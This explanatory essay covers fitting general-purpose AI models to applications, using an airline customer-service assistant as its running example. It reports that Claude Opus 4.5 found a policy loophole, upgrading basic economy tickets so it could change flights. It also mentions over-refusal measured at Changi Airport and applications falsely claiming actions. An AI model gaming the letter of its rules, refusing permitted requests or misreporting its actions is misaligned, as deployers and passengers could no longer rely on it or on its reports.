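# Evaluating and aligning general-purpose AI models for specific applications

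## From general-purpose model to application

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from broad data and can do many kinds of task, including ones its developer did not specifically plan for. The same model can summarise a contract, write code or answer a passenger who has missed a flight. An application is a product built on such a model for a particular use, such as an airline's customer-service chat. Turning a model into an application takes a good deal of work, and people who build and test these products disagree about how much of that work will remain as models improve.

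### The model and what surrounds it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a general-purpose model is built. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, first collects and cleans an enormous amount of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. The developer then pre-trains the model on billions or trillions of examples. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any particular use. In post-training, the developer refines the base model, partly by fine-tuning, which means training the weights further on examples or rewards chosen for a use.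 Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why most organisations start from a model that someone else has built.

What reaches a customer is more than the weights. GPT-5 is a model, in the example Bengio and colleagues give, while ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Much of the literature calls the whole an "AI system"; "application" means the same thing here. Scaffolding is everything in the application except the weights: the prompts, the retrieved documents, the tools, the filters and the interface. (Some writers keep the word for the software that lets a model plan and use tools.)

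The deployer is the organisation that puts the application into use, often a different company from the developer. It supplies most of the deployment context, which covers the users, their tasks, the workflow, the rules and the human oversight around the application. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the user from the "affected entity", who bears the consequences of what the application does. For example, if a passenger cancels a shared booking through a chat window, their travelling companion is affected but is not the user.

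### An airline's assistant, from policy to monitoring

An airline that wants a website assistant to answer questions about bookings and issue refunds first needs rules for it to follow. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025), a simulated test for customer-service agents (models that act through tools as well as talk), includes a complete policy for an invented airline. The policy's cancellation rules are a good example.

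Once the passenger has flown any part of the trip, the assistant must hand the case to a human. Otherwise it may cancel if any one of these conditions holds:

- the passenger booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline cancelled the flight;
- the ticket is business class;
- the passenger has travel insurance and it covers the reason for cancelling.

The refund goes to the original payment method within 5 to 7 business days. The assistant must list the details and get an explicit yes before it changes anything in the booking database. The booking software does not check the conditions, so if the model calls the cancellation tool for a passenger who does not qualify, the cancellation still goes through. Unless the airline adds its own check, it relies on the model alone to follow the policy and avoid wrong refunds.

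A general-purpose model may have learned a lot about airlines, but it still needs the specific airline's policy and the passenger's reservation. The deployer therefore puts the policy in the model's standing instructions and connects the model to the airline's database. In the benchmark, the airline agent has six tools that read records and six that change them.

Written rules don't settle every case. The insurance in this policy gives a full refund when the passenger cancels for health or weather reasons, but the policy doesn't specify whose health, so a passenger whose mother has just gone into hospital may or may not qualify. Somebody at the airline has to decide, and the builders and testers need a usable record of the decision. Annotation provides that record. People or models judge example conversations and record what counts as acceptable behaviour in the application. An annotator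 might mark a reply that refunds the hospital case as correct, mark an otherwise identical reply to an uninsured passenger as a violation, and note which rule decided each case.

The practice predates current models. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) traces it to datasets such as the Action-Based Conversations Dataset of 2021, which labelled the policy-bound actions in service dialogues between humans. It also cites audits showing that small ambiguities in a policy rule could change whether a run of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, counted as a success. The hospital question therefore also matters for testing, because nobody can grade that conversation until the airline answers it.

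With rules and examples in hand, the deployer can start steering, which means using any method that changes the model's behaviour towards the chosen use. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, catalogue 48 techniques and sort them by, among other things, what they change and how long the change lasts. An airline is most likely to hear about these:

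- Prompting puts instructions, and sometimes sample answers, into the text the model receives.
- Retrieval looks up relevant documents, such as the current fare rules, and adds them to that text when a question comes in.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the weights further on examples of the answers the deployer wants.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small part of the model, or a small module added to it.
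- Reinforcement learning trains the weights on rewards, which may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check such as whether the right refund went through.
- Knowledge editing alters particular facts the model has stored.
- Activation steering shifts the model's internal signals while it is producing an answer.

Afdideh and colleagues leave output filters out of their catalogue because a filter constrains the output without changing the model. That distinction makes little practical difference to the airline, because a filter that stops the assistant from promising cash is as much a part of the application as the prompt.

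The next step is to test the model, the application or both. Model-level evaluation tests a model outside any particular application, usually on standard benchmarks, while application-level evaluation tests the whole application on cases that represent its actual use. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI), warns that a model with strong leaderboard results may still fail once it is combined with a deployer's data, filters and workflows. It advises evaluators to access the application as a customer would, with the same tools and filters, but in a copy isolated from live bookings.

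For the airline, a tester might play a passenger who wants to cancel a reservation, then check both the reply and the reservation database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the failures that arise naturally in customer service: incorrect information, broken policies, unfinished transactions and misunderstood requests. Singapore AISI adds false claims by the application that it has taken an action, which a tester who reads only the transcript will miss. The grader can be a person, a set of fixed rules or a model judge, which is a language model that grades the outputs of a model or application. The airline also has to decide what counts as a pass. It might fail the application for a single refund to a stranger's card, but compare its rate of ordinary mistakes with that of the airline's own staff.

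The work continues after release, because customers bring cases that no tester thought of. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those that arise in use, such as when a storm sends thousands of insured passengers to the chat window in one afternoon. The airline may also revise its fares, or the developer may replace the model. After each change, the deployer can run a regression test, which repeats a fixed set of cases to find behaviour that has become worse.

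*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, illustrates why a deployed chatbot needs monitoring. In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, a passenger asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's own web page, which ruled out claims after travel. By February 2023, the passenger had sent the airline a screenshot, and a representative had conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem for correction.

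The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It called the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case cannot be used as evidence about language models. But the tribunal did hold the deployer responsible for its application's mistake.

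### The same answer, right and wrong

A tester needs the policy and the customer's record to judge whether a reply such as "I have cancelled that for you, and the refund will reach your card in 5 to 7 business days" is correct. Barres and colleagues also wrote a policy for an online shop, which accepts "no longer needed" as one of two reasons for cancelling a pending order. Under that policy, the reply is correct if the customer gives that reason and paid by credit card, but wrong if they paid by gift card, because gift card refunds are immediate. The reply would also be wrong if the airline's assistant sent it to a passenger who bought an uninsured economy ticket last week and has changed plans, because the airline's policy forbids that refund.

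Tolerance for error differs as well. If the model only drafts replies, the employee who checks each one can correct a misquoted refund rule before sending it. If the model itself cancels an airline ticket by mistake, the passenger may lose a seat that is no longer on sale at the old price. If it cancels a shop order by mistake, the customer can usually order again. The same error rate could therefore be fine for the drafting tool, bearable for the shop and unacceptable for the airline.

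Whether an answer is good enough also depends on who reads it. In the phone-company part of τ²-bench, some simulated customers know phones well and others have little technical knowledge. An instruction to reset the access-point settings may be enough for the first group but useless to the second. Readers also differ in how well they know the rules. The tribunal in the Air Canada case accepted that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. An experienced refunds clerk who got the same wrong answer from an internal tool might well have caught it.

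### Capability, alignment and assurance

Arguments about applications often conflate three distinct properties: capability, alignment and assurance. Capability is what the model can do, such as working out from the policy and the reservation that this passenger does not qualify. Alignment is whether it does the task as required, such as still declining when the passenger pleads. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and add that the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Application-level alignment is a narrower term for finished products. It means making the application behave as its deployer's rules, its users' needs and the interests of those affected require. Assurance is evidence and argument sufficient to justify relying on the application for a stated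 use. It is closely related to a "safety case", which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context.

An episode from late 2025 illustrates all of them. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.5 on the airline tasks of τ²-bench and described the result in the model's system card (2025). Under the benchmark's policy, passengers cannot change flights on a basic economy ticket, but they can pay to move to a higher cabin, where flight changes are allowed. When simulated passengers in distress asked to change basic economy flights, the model sometimes combined these rules by upgrading the ticket and then changing the flight, with the option of downgrading afterwards. Each step complied with the letter of the policy, but the grading rubric expected a refusal and marked these runs as failures.

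The model was clearly capable enough, since it found a loophole that the people who wrote the rules had missed. Whether it was aligned is harder to judge. In the system card, Anthropic treated the behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions, and reported that the behaviour stopped when the instructions spelled out the intent to prevent any path to a modification. In an engineering post of January 2026, the company instead emphasised that the model had "failed" the test as written but found a better solution for the user. Both descriptions are fair. The passenger's needs conflicted with the airline's rules, and only the airline can say how far its staff or software may go in finding a way round them.

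The evidence was also weaker than it looked. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1%, almost the same as the 70% scored by the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Anthropic corrected faults in the tasks and the grading, including the loopholes, the scores were 87.8% and 77.4%. These are a developer's figures for its own models, and both models have since been superseded. But an airline choosing between the two on the original scores would have seen almost no difference, while the corrected scores were about ten points apart. Anthropic advised against relying on the airline section to measure whether a model follows a policy.

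Better models do remove some of the work. On the phone-company tasks, Barres and colleagues reported success rates of 34% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 49% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in June 2025. Anthropic reported 98.2% for Opus 4.5, released that November. Anthropic had added some text to the prompts, so the results are not directly comparable, but the added text alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. In the airline case, by contrast, a person closed the loophole by reading the transcripts, working out what the airline must have meant, and rewriting the policy. People disagree about how much of that kind of work, from writing the rules to monitoring the released product, a better model makes unnecessary.

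## The case that better general models suffice

Some developers of general-purpose models expect better models to remove most of the work of fitting them to an application. In the airline's case, they would argue that the training data already covers most of what passengers ask about, because the internet is full of fare rules, insurance terms and complaints about cancelled flights. They would also argue that a good enough model can work out the task by reading the airline's policy, much as a new employee would, and that the next model may not have the weaknesses the airline would spend six months engineering around.

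### From chess to GPT-3

The historical argument usually starts with Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods which exploit growing computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject, "and by a large margin". The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in a human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs that encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

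Sutton's explanation is that researchers work as if computing power were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computing power becomes available. The built-in knowledge helps at first, then stops helping and can even get in the way.

The essay is about research methods and doesn't discuss whether a finished product needs testing. To apply it to adaptation, one has to argue that a deployer who scripts a model's every step, or trains it on a few thousand in-house examples, is repeating the chess researchers' mistake. That seems plausible for skills a model can learn from data, such as understanding a rambling complaint, but much less plausible for the refund rules. No amount of search or learning would discover that the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours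 rather than 48, because the airline chose the number.

A year after Sutton's essay, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave the argument experimental support. At the time, researchers usually fine-tuned a pre-trained model on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. The OpenAI team objected that this made every new task expensive, and pointed out that people can often pick up a task from a brief instruction or a couple of examples. They also argued that a large model trained on a narrow set of examples can learn accidental patterns. Suppose nearly every passenger who mentioned a hospital in the airline's old chats also had insurance. A model fine-tuned on those chats might learn to refund anyone who mentions a hospital.

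"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested an alternative to fine-tuning called in-context learning. After GPT-3 was trained, its 175 billion weights were left unchanged. Each prompt contained an instruction and a new case to answer, along with no examples, one example, or as many as would fit (typically 10 to 100). GPT-3 answered by continuing the text. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last score beat fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up.

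The improvement with size was just as important. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, had scored 55 points on CoQA, a test of answering conversational questions about a passage. GPT-3 scored 81.5 when given only an instruction and 85.0 when also given examples. Larger models also tended to gain more from the examples in the prompt, so in-context learning looked likely to keep improving as models grew.

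In 2020, though, this was only a promising trend. GPT-3 still trailed the best fine-tuned models on CoQA, and it struggled with some tests of reading and logical inference. Brown and colleagues also left open whether the model learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had met in training. The difference may not matter for an airline with ordinary rules, but if the model mostly recognises familiar tasks, one would expect it to have trouble with an unusual refund rule.

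### Work that the next model overtakes

The more recent argument comes from people who have seen their own engineering become obsolete. Noam Brown, a reasoning researcher at OpenAI (not the Brown of the GPT-3 paper), made it in June 2025 in the Latent Space interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said, "The ideal harness is no harness," where "harness" means scaffolding.

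His main example was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers had previously built elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. The new models did it when given just the question, and in many ways the extra machinery made the results worse. He expected scale to make much of the scaffolding built on top of reasoning models unnecessary too. He accepted that scaffolding helped at the time, and that a team whose product benefited should use it, but he advised against spending six months on something that might be useless six months later. In *RL for LLMs* (2026), slides for a Stanford course, he still credited progress since 2019 mainly to scaling data and computing power.

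Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, applies Sutton's lesson to products. *Boris Cherny on Claude Code* (2026), a third party's notes on an interview from that February, reports his view that a more general model will always eventually outperform a more specialised one. He therefore advises against fine-tuning for a specific task without a compelling reason. According to the notes, the next model release typically wipes out the 10–20% gains from scaffolding, though they include no measurements to support that figure. In another interview, which Versolexis transcribed, Cherny advised founders to build for "the model six months from now" and said that no part of Claude Code was more than six months old.

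Cherny and Noam Brown mainly object to software that dictates how the model does a task. They would still give the model more than a question. Any assistant would need the airline's policy and a connection to the booking database. Cherny would give the model a tool for fetching the context it needs. Brown was happy for a chess-playing model to have a tool that checks whether a move is legal, but not for it to make illegal moves and take them back, because a robot that has broken something cannot undo the damage. By that reasoning, the airline could give its assistant a tool that checks whether a passenger qualifies before the assistant cancels a ticket.

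Noam Brown, one of the clearest advocates of waiting for better models, also made an exception for reinforcement fine-tuning on a developer's own data. He thought this work would keep its value because the general model often won't have been trained on that data, and the developer can use it again to tune the next model.

Decent evidence supports the general point, including the leap in τ²-bench's phone-company scores between June and November 2025. A phone company that had spent those months fine-tuning GPT-4.1 would have needed an enormous improvement just to match Claude Opus 4.5, which it could rent. But Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in price-performance in their data than models did. Noam Brown and Cherny also work for companies that sell general models, so they have both a commercial interest in the advice and unusually good knowledge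 of what is coming.

### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

In August 2024, OpenAI was still promoting fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) advertised a coding assistant from the company Cosine, built on a fine-tuned GPT-4o, that had just set a record of 43.8% on a software-engineering benchmark. OpenAI also promised further investment in customisation.

Less than two years later, OpenAI began to close its self-serve fine-tuning platform, where customers upload examples and start the training themselves. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable:

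- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on the platform could not start.
- From 2 July 2026, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days could not create new training jobs.
- From 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers will not be able to create them either.

Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model underneath.

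OpenAI gave no reason in the timetable or in the notice it added to its 2024 post. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), a post on the blog of Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models". OpenAI also wrote that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. The quotation is secondhand, but a customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, also referred to better instruction-following in the new models.

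If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI gave up a paid service partly because its general models had made the service less necessary. That would be good evidence for the view, but outsiders have also suggested commercial explanations. A poster in the same thread guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power, and another developer, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, wondered whether it wanted to save money.

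A bigger problem is that OpenAI had not opened its newest models to fine-tuning. OpenAI's developer guide, *Model optimization*, lists only GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, all from 2024 or 2025. By 2026, customers had to choose between a fine-tuned old model and an untuned new one, so demand for fine-tuning would probably have fallen even if tuning GPT-5.5 would have been very useful. The decline OpenAI reported therefore can't show how much a customer would gain by tuning a current model.

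Not all other sellers reached the same conclusion. In February, Microsoft (2026), which offers OpenAI's models through its cloud, planned to let customers keep training GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until the base models were retired. New customers, however, had only until the end of March to start. Sawers reported in May that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and, through Amazon, Anthropic's Claude.

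Some customers still wanted the service. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 to play characters wrote that prompting and retrieval weren't enough for a consistent personality. OpenAI's guide, which the company is moving to its legacy documentation, also lists benefits of fine-tuning that apply even when a model follows instructions well. Customers can train on more examples than fit in a prompt, save money by using shorter prompts, or teach a small, cheap model a single task.

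Some of the work may also have moved elsewhere. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells AI monitoring tools, as saying that a few specialist companies now train models more than ever, while everyone else has shifted the effort into prompts, tools and tests. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) raises the possibility that the large developers are training their models for a handful of uses, such as coding, and for their own scaffolding. If so, a coding company would need to do little adaptation because the developer had already done it, but the airline couldn't count on the same help.

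### Less work, fewer failures, no testing

Most of the evidence above concerns whether better models need less adaptation. Whether they fail less, and whether applications built on them still need testing, are separate questions, though people often treat a yes to the first as settling all three. If the airline replaces a fine-tuned model with a newer one that follows the policy equally well from the prompt, it no longer has to fine-tune, but its passengers get just as many wrong refunds as before.

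The phone-company scores are some evidence that better models fail less, at least for the cases in that benchmark. The GPT-3 paper also warns that narrow training can teach a model accidental patterns, which is a reason to expect fewer mistakes of that kind when a deployer avoids such training. But a lower average failure rate doesn't show which mistakes remain or how serious they are.

The conclusion that an application needs no assurance of its own also depends on evidence from elsewhere being enough to show that the application's failures are rare and mild enough for its use. Suppose the airline will accept one wrongful cancellation in 10,000 conversations, and each new model halves the rate. The airline still doesn't know whether the current model has reached one in 10,000, and even if it has, the airline needs a reason to believe so. Without testing its own application, it would have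 to rely on the developer's tests, benchmark scores or other customers' experience.

Noam Brown's remarks about scaffolding don't commit him to this premise, and Cherny's practice conflicts with it. In the February interview, which Versolexis also transcribed, Cherny said that Claude reviews every code change at Anthropic and that a human review follows. He wanted a person to look at all code except prototypes that would never run anywhere. According to *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, Anthropic also used the tool internally for four or five months before its release to study its safety in real use. OpenAI tells developers that they must "constantly measure and tune" their applications. All of them can expect less adaptation and still want testing without contradicting themselves.

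If models became reliable across thousands of different company policies, an airline could reasonably argue that its assistant would handle one more policy of the same kind. Similarly, a shop doesn't check that its database can add, and an airline may hire an experienced clerk based on references, without testing the clerk on every fare rule. The airline would still need grounds to think that its own policy was of the same kind, including in the rare cases where mistakes cost the most.

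It would also need to know that the rest of the application was sound, which no model can guarantee. Even a model that read the airline's policy perfectly couldn't tell whether the insurance covers a passenger whose mother is in hospital, because the airline hasn't decided. A more capable model can even expose faults in the rules, as Opus 4.5 did with the basic economy loophole.

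## The case for specifying and testing each application

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues at Oxford argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) that tests of a model alone cannot support a claim about the finished product. They accept that model-level evaluation is useful for learning about models, but object to inferring from "this model scored well" that "this assistant will behave well with our passengers".

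### One model, two clinical tools

Vishwarupe and colleagues write their argument as a formula, B = f(M, S, C), where B is the behaviour of the deployed application, M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding and C is the deployment context. They use the formula only to show that behaviour depends on all three inputs, and don't try to work out f.

One example is two clinical decision-support tools that run on identical weights. The first passes each question straight to the model and returns the first answer. The second has scaffolding that makes the model prompt the clinician for the patient's history, current medicines and known allergies before it recommends anything. When a clinician asks about a drug interaction, the first tool answers the question as asked, while the second lists the missing patient information and gives no recommendation until the clinician supplies it.

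Suppose a hospital has to choose between these tools and has only the test results for the model. Both tools use the same M, so their results are identical, and adding more benchmark questions would not help the hospital tell them apart. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, because the data would look the same whichever tool were better. The hospital can infer B from M only if it holds S and C fixed or assumes that they make no difference.

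Context also affects which behaviour is right, and the formula leaves that out. The clarifying tool is probably safer for a patient typing at home, but a hospital pharmacist with the full record open might find its questions a waste of time and go back to the direct tool. A deployer therefore has to specify what it wants before it can test whether the application is good enough.

The logic seems sound, but a single example shows only that model-level evidence *can* be insufficient. How much behaviour varies with S and C is an empirical question. If nearly every airline assistant built on a model made about the same number of mistakes, whatever its prompt and tools, the model's record would be a good guide to the next airline's assistant. Car buyers use crash-test ratings similarly, although no rating determines what will happen to a particular driver.

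Scaffolding can make a model's behaviour better as well as worse, so an application may perform above or below the model's own score. For example, Vishwarupe and colleagues' clarifying tool asks for information that their direct tool does not. They therefore seem wrong to treat evidence from a simpler setting, such as single answers to fixed questions, as an upper bound on what one can claim about the deployed application.

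### What 16 benchmarks leave out

If benchmarks already covered most of what matters in use, the gap between M and B might be small in practice. To check this, Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 benchmarks. They defined eight features of a conversation or a working environment, then had two coders from outside the team score each benchmark by reading its paper and documentation, without running any models. A benchmark got 0 if it ignored a feature, 1 if it covered the feature partly or incidentally, and 2 if it explicitly measured it. The coders had to support every score above 0 with a quotation.

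The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement one would expect by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, came to 0.87. They had most trouble with unclear requests, where kappa was only 0.58 across the first 11 benchmarks. The final scores add up as follows:

| Feature | Benchmarks scoring 1 or 2 | Benchmarks scoring 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Handling unclear requests | 6 | 1 |
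| Letting the user steer how the model works | 1 | 0 |
| Helping the user check the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping track over several turns | 7 | 4 |
| Building a shared understanding | 6 | 2 |
| Sharing the work of fixing misunderstandings | 2 | 1 |
| Adapting to a particular user | 2 | 1 |
| Realistic workflow, rules and oversight | 11 | 1 |

The main finding is that all 16 benchmarks scored zero on whether they give credit for helping users check an answer. For example, a passenger who is told that a ticket is not refundable can check this if the assistant cites the fare rule and the booking details it relied on. The finding depends on a strict definition of such help. One coder wanted to give partial credit to HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, because it includes measures of explanation. The other thought those measures served researchers rather than users, and the team settled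 on zero. The team also gave no credit for a model's written chain of reasoning, since the benchmarks that rely on it don't test whether it helps a user check anything.

τ-bench, the predecessor of the airline test described earlier, came out joint top with 8 of a possible 16 points. It was the only benchmark to get full marks for realistic workflow. So even an airline that picked the most relevant benchmark on the list would learn nothing about whether passengers can check what the assistant tells them.

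Realistic data did not solve the problem. WildBench draws its tasks from more than a million real conversations with chatbots, some of them several turns long, but grades only a single response against a checklist. Arena-Hard uses prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, where people chat with models and vote on the answers. Chatbot Arena scored 4 points in the audit, and Arena-Hard scored 1.

One objection Vishwarupe and colleagues answer is that only model-level tests allow comparison between laboratories, because every deployment is different. They reply that researchers have put comparability ahead of validity, and they propose testing different models inside the same scaffolding. That would make comparisons fairer, but the airline's scaffolding would still be different from the one used in the tests.

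Another objection is that companies already measure their products in use, through usage data and experiments on live customers. The Oxford researchers accept this, but reply that these data reflect the deployer's goals and can miss the user's. If an airline passenger entitled to a refund is wrongly refused and gives up, the conversation may look quickly resolved in the usage data. In response to the complaint that their sample was too small, the researchers added five benchmarks to the original 11, and the zeros remained.

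The objection that Vishwarupe and colleagues answer least fully is that their rubric comes from one literature, the study of how people interact with computers. Three of its eight features rest on the team's own earlier work. They concede that the rubric isn't neutral and say that one drawn from another tradition would complement their findings. Such a rubric might also change a deployer's priorities. For example, a security researcher would probably ask whether a benchmark includes hostile instructions planted in a retrieved document, which none of the eight features covers. The audit also can't show that the missing features cause failures, since an assistant might issue every refund correctly without ever helping anyone check its work.

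### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In a small experiment, the Oxford researchers found that a prompt that transformed one model's answers left another's unchanged. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, show a much larger effect. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for OpenAI's new flagship model, published on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness, or scaffolding, and 99.9% with another.

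The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model. Under this harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects between one request and the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories so the model can reuse earlier work.

The headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, maximum for the Standard harness and high for the adapter. ARC Prize gives enough detail to compare like with like:

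| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same reasoning effort, switching from the Standard harness to the adapter added between 36 and 80 points. Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the adapter, though the Standard scores alone would have suggested that it mattered a great deal. The adapter run at maximum effort also cost less, about $17,000 against $26,000 for the Standard run.

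OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and compacted its history. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own later results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

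These differences can mislead anyone comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far better, but readers who saw only the larger gap credited the model's weights with some of the improvement that came from the scaffolding.

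ARC Prize changed S and left C alone, and it measured skill at closed games with fixed rules, which is weak evidence of whether an airline's model will obey a refund policy. The effect is probably smaller for a question the model can answer in one turn, because there is no earlier reasoning to lose. The result could also support the view that better general models will suffice, since the settings that helped are ones OpenAI already uses in its own products, and an airline could switch them on without building anything elaborate. But the airline would still need to know which settings were used to get a published score, and whether its own application uses the same ones.

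### What the model has no way of knowing

Scaffolding can change what a model does with the information it has. In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on information the model never gets. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about AI safety by looking at the model alone.

Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may say only that a project deadline is close and that the recipient should click to complete a form. An honest colleague could send the same message. The harm lies in the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to when it writes the email. To stop the model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences against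 misuse to be outside the model, like existing email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

The same problem can arise at the airline. A thief who has stolen a passenger's login can ask to cancel a booking in the same words the real passenger would use. A model that reads the conversation more carefully won't necessarily detect the difference, but a confirmation code sent to the passenger's phone might reveal it. A tester who examined only the model wouldn't know whether the airline had added that check.

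Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower claim than their title suggests. They write mainly about deliberate misuse and ordinary rule-breaking such as cheating on homework, and say that the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and hostile inputs. They also say developers should train models to refuse to produce output that is wrong in any context, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Their essay doesn't cover the problem of people relying on faulty legal or medical advice, but they think studying models makes sense in that case.

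In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) objected to any blanket rule, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or its context, and that deciding which takes skill. That position is quite close to the essay's once its exceptions are included, and it seems more useful for a deployer. A model that often invents fare rules is a poor choice for any airline, and model-level tests can reveal that early and with little effort.

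The missing-information argument is also weaker for a cooperative deployer than for an attacker, who hides the malicious web page from the model. The airline can give its assistant the booking record, the policy and the result of an identity check, and a better model may make better use of them. But someone still has to decide what information the assistant needs and check whether it receives it.

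### Seventeen applications in Singapore

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot applied this kind of testing to real products. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the pilot in February 2025 and described it in *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025). The pilot brought together 17 organisations that had built or deployed applications and 16 specialist testing firms. Its rules required an outside firm to test the application itself, and excluded prototypes.

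Twelve of the applications served an organisation's own staff and five served customers or the public. A person took part in the workflow in 12 cases. Sixteen applications were live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users.

Each deployer first chose the risks that mattered most to it. Accuracy was the most common choice, with 15 applications, followed by content safety and breaches of rules specific to the use, with nine each. Within these broad categories, deployers had very different concerns. Fourtitude, which makes a customer-service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities, worried about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. Standard Chartered, a bank whose application drafts emails to wealthy clients, worried about breaking the rules on investment advice. Changi Airport measured how often its virtual assistant refused requests it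 should have answered, a fault that a test for harmful content would miss.

Even a standard measure could need changing. A general score for the quality of a summary may give equal weight to every important claim in the source, but the AI Verify Foundation points out that a wrong number of polyps could make an entire summary of a colonoscopy report unacceptable. The foundation also warns that some faithfulness scores measure whether the source supports an answer, while others measure only whether the source contradicts it. If the airline's policy never mentions lounge access, an assistant that promises it could pass the weaker test.

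Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records for its medical-report summariser, but people had to annotate them again before an automated test could use them. The firm testing a road-safety chatbot used a language model to write questions from the source document. For the airport, testers invented types of traveller with help from the business, then generated large numbers of prompts based on those types.

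The foundation writes that testers used data specific to the application most often, but its chart puts another method first:

| Test method | Applications |
|---|---|
| Simulation of unusual cases | 10 |
| Data specific to the application | 9 |
| Red-teaming, in which testers try to make the application fail | 7 |
| Standard benchmarks | 5 |

The difference between ten and nine hardly matters, and many testers combined methods. The small number who used benchmarks is more informative. They used them for risks that many applications share, such as toxic content or security, not to check answers drawn from a deployer's own documents. That fits the Oxford argument, at least as a description of what these firms thought worth doing.

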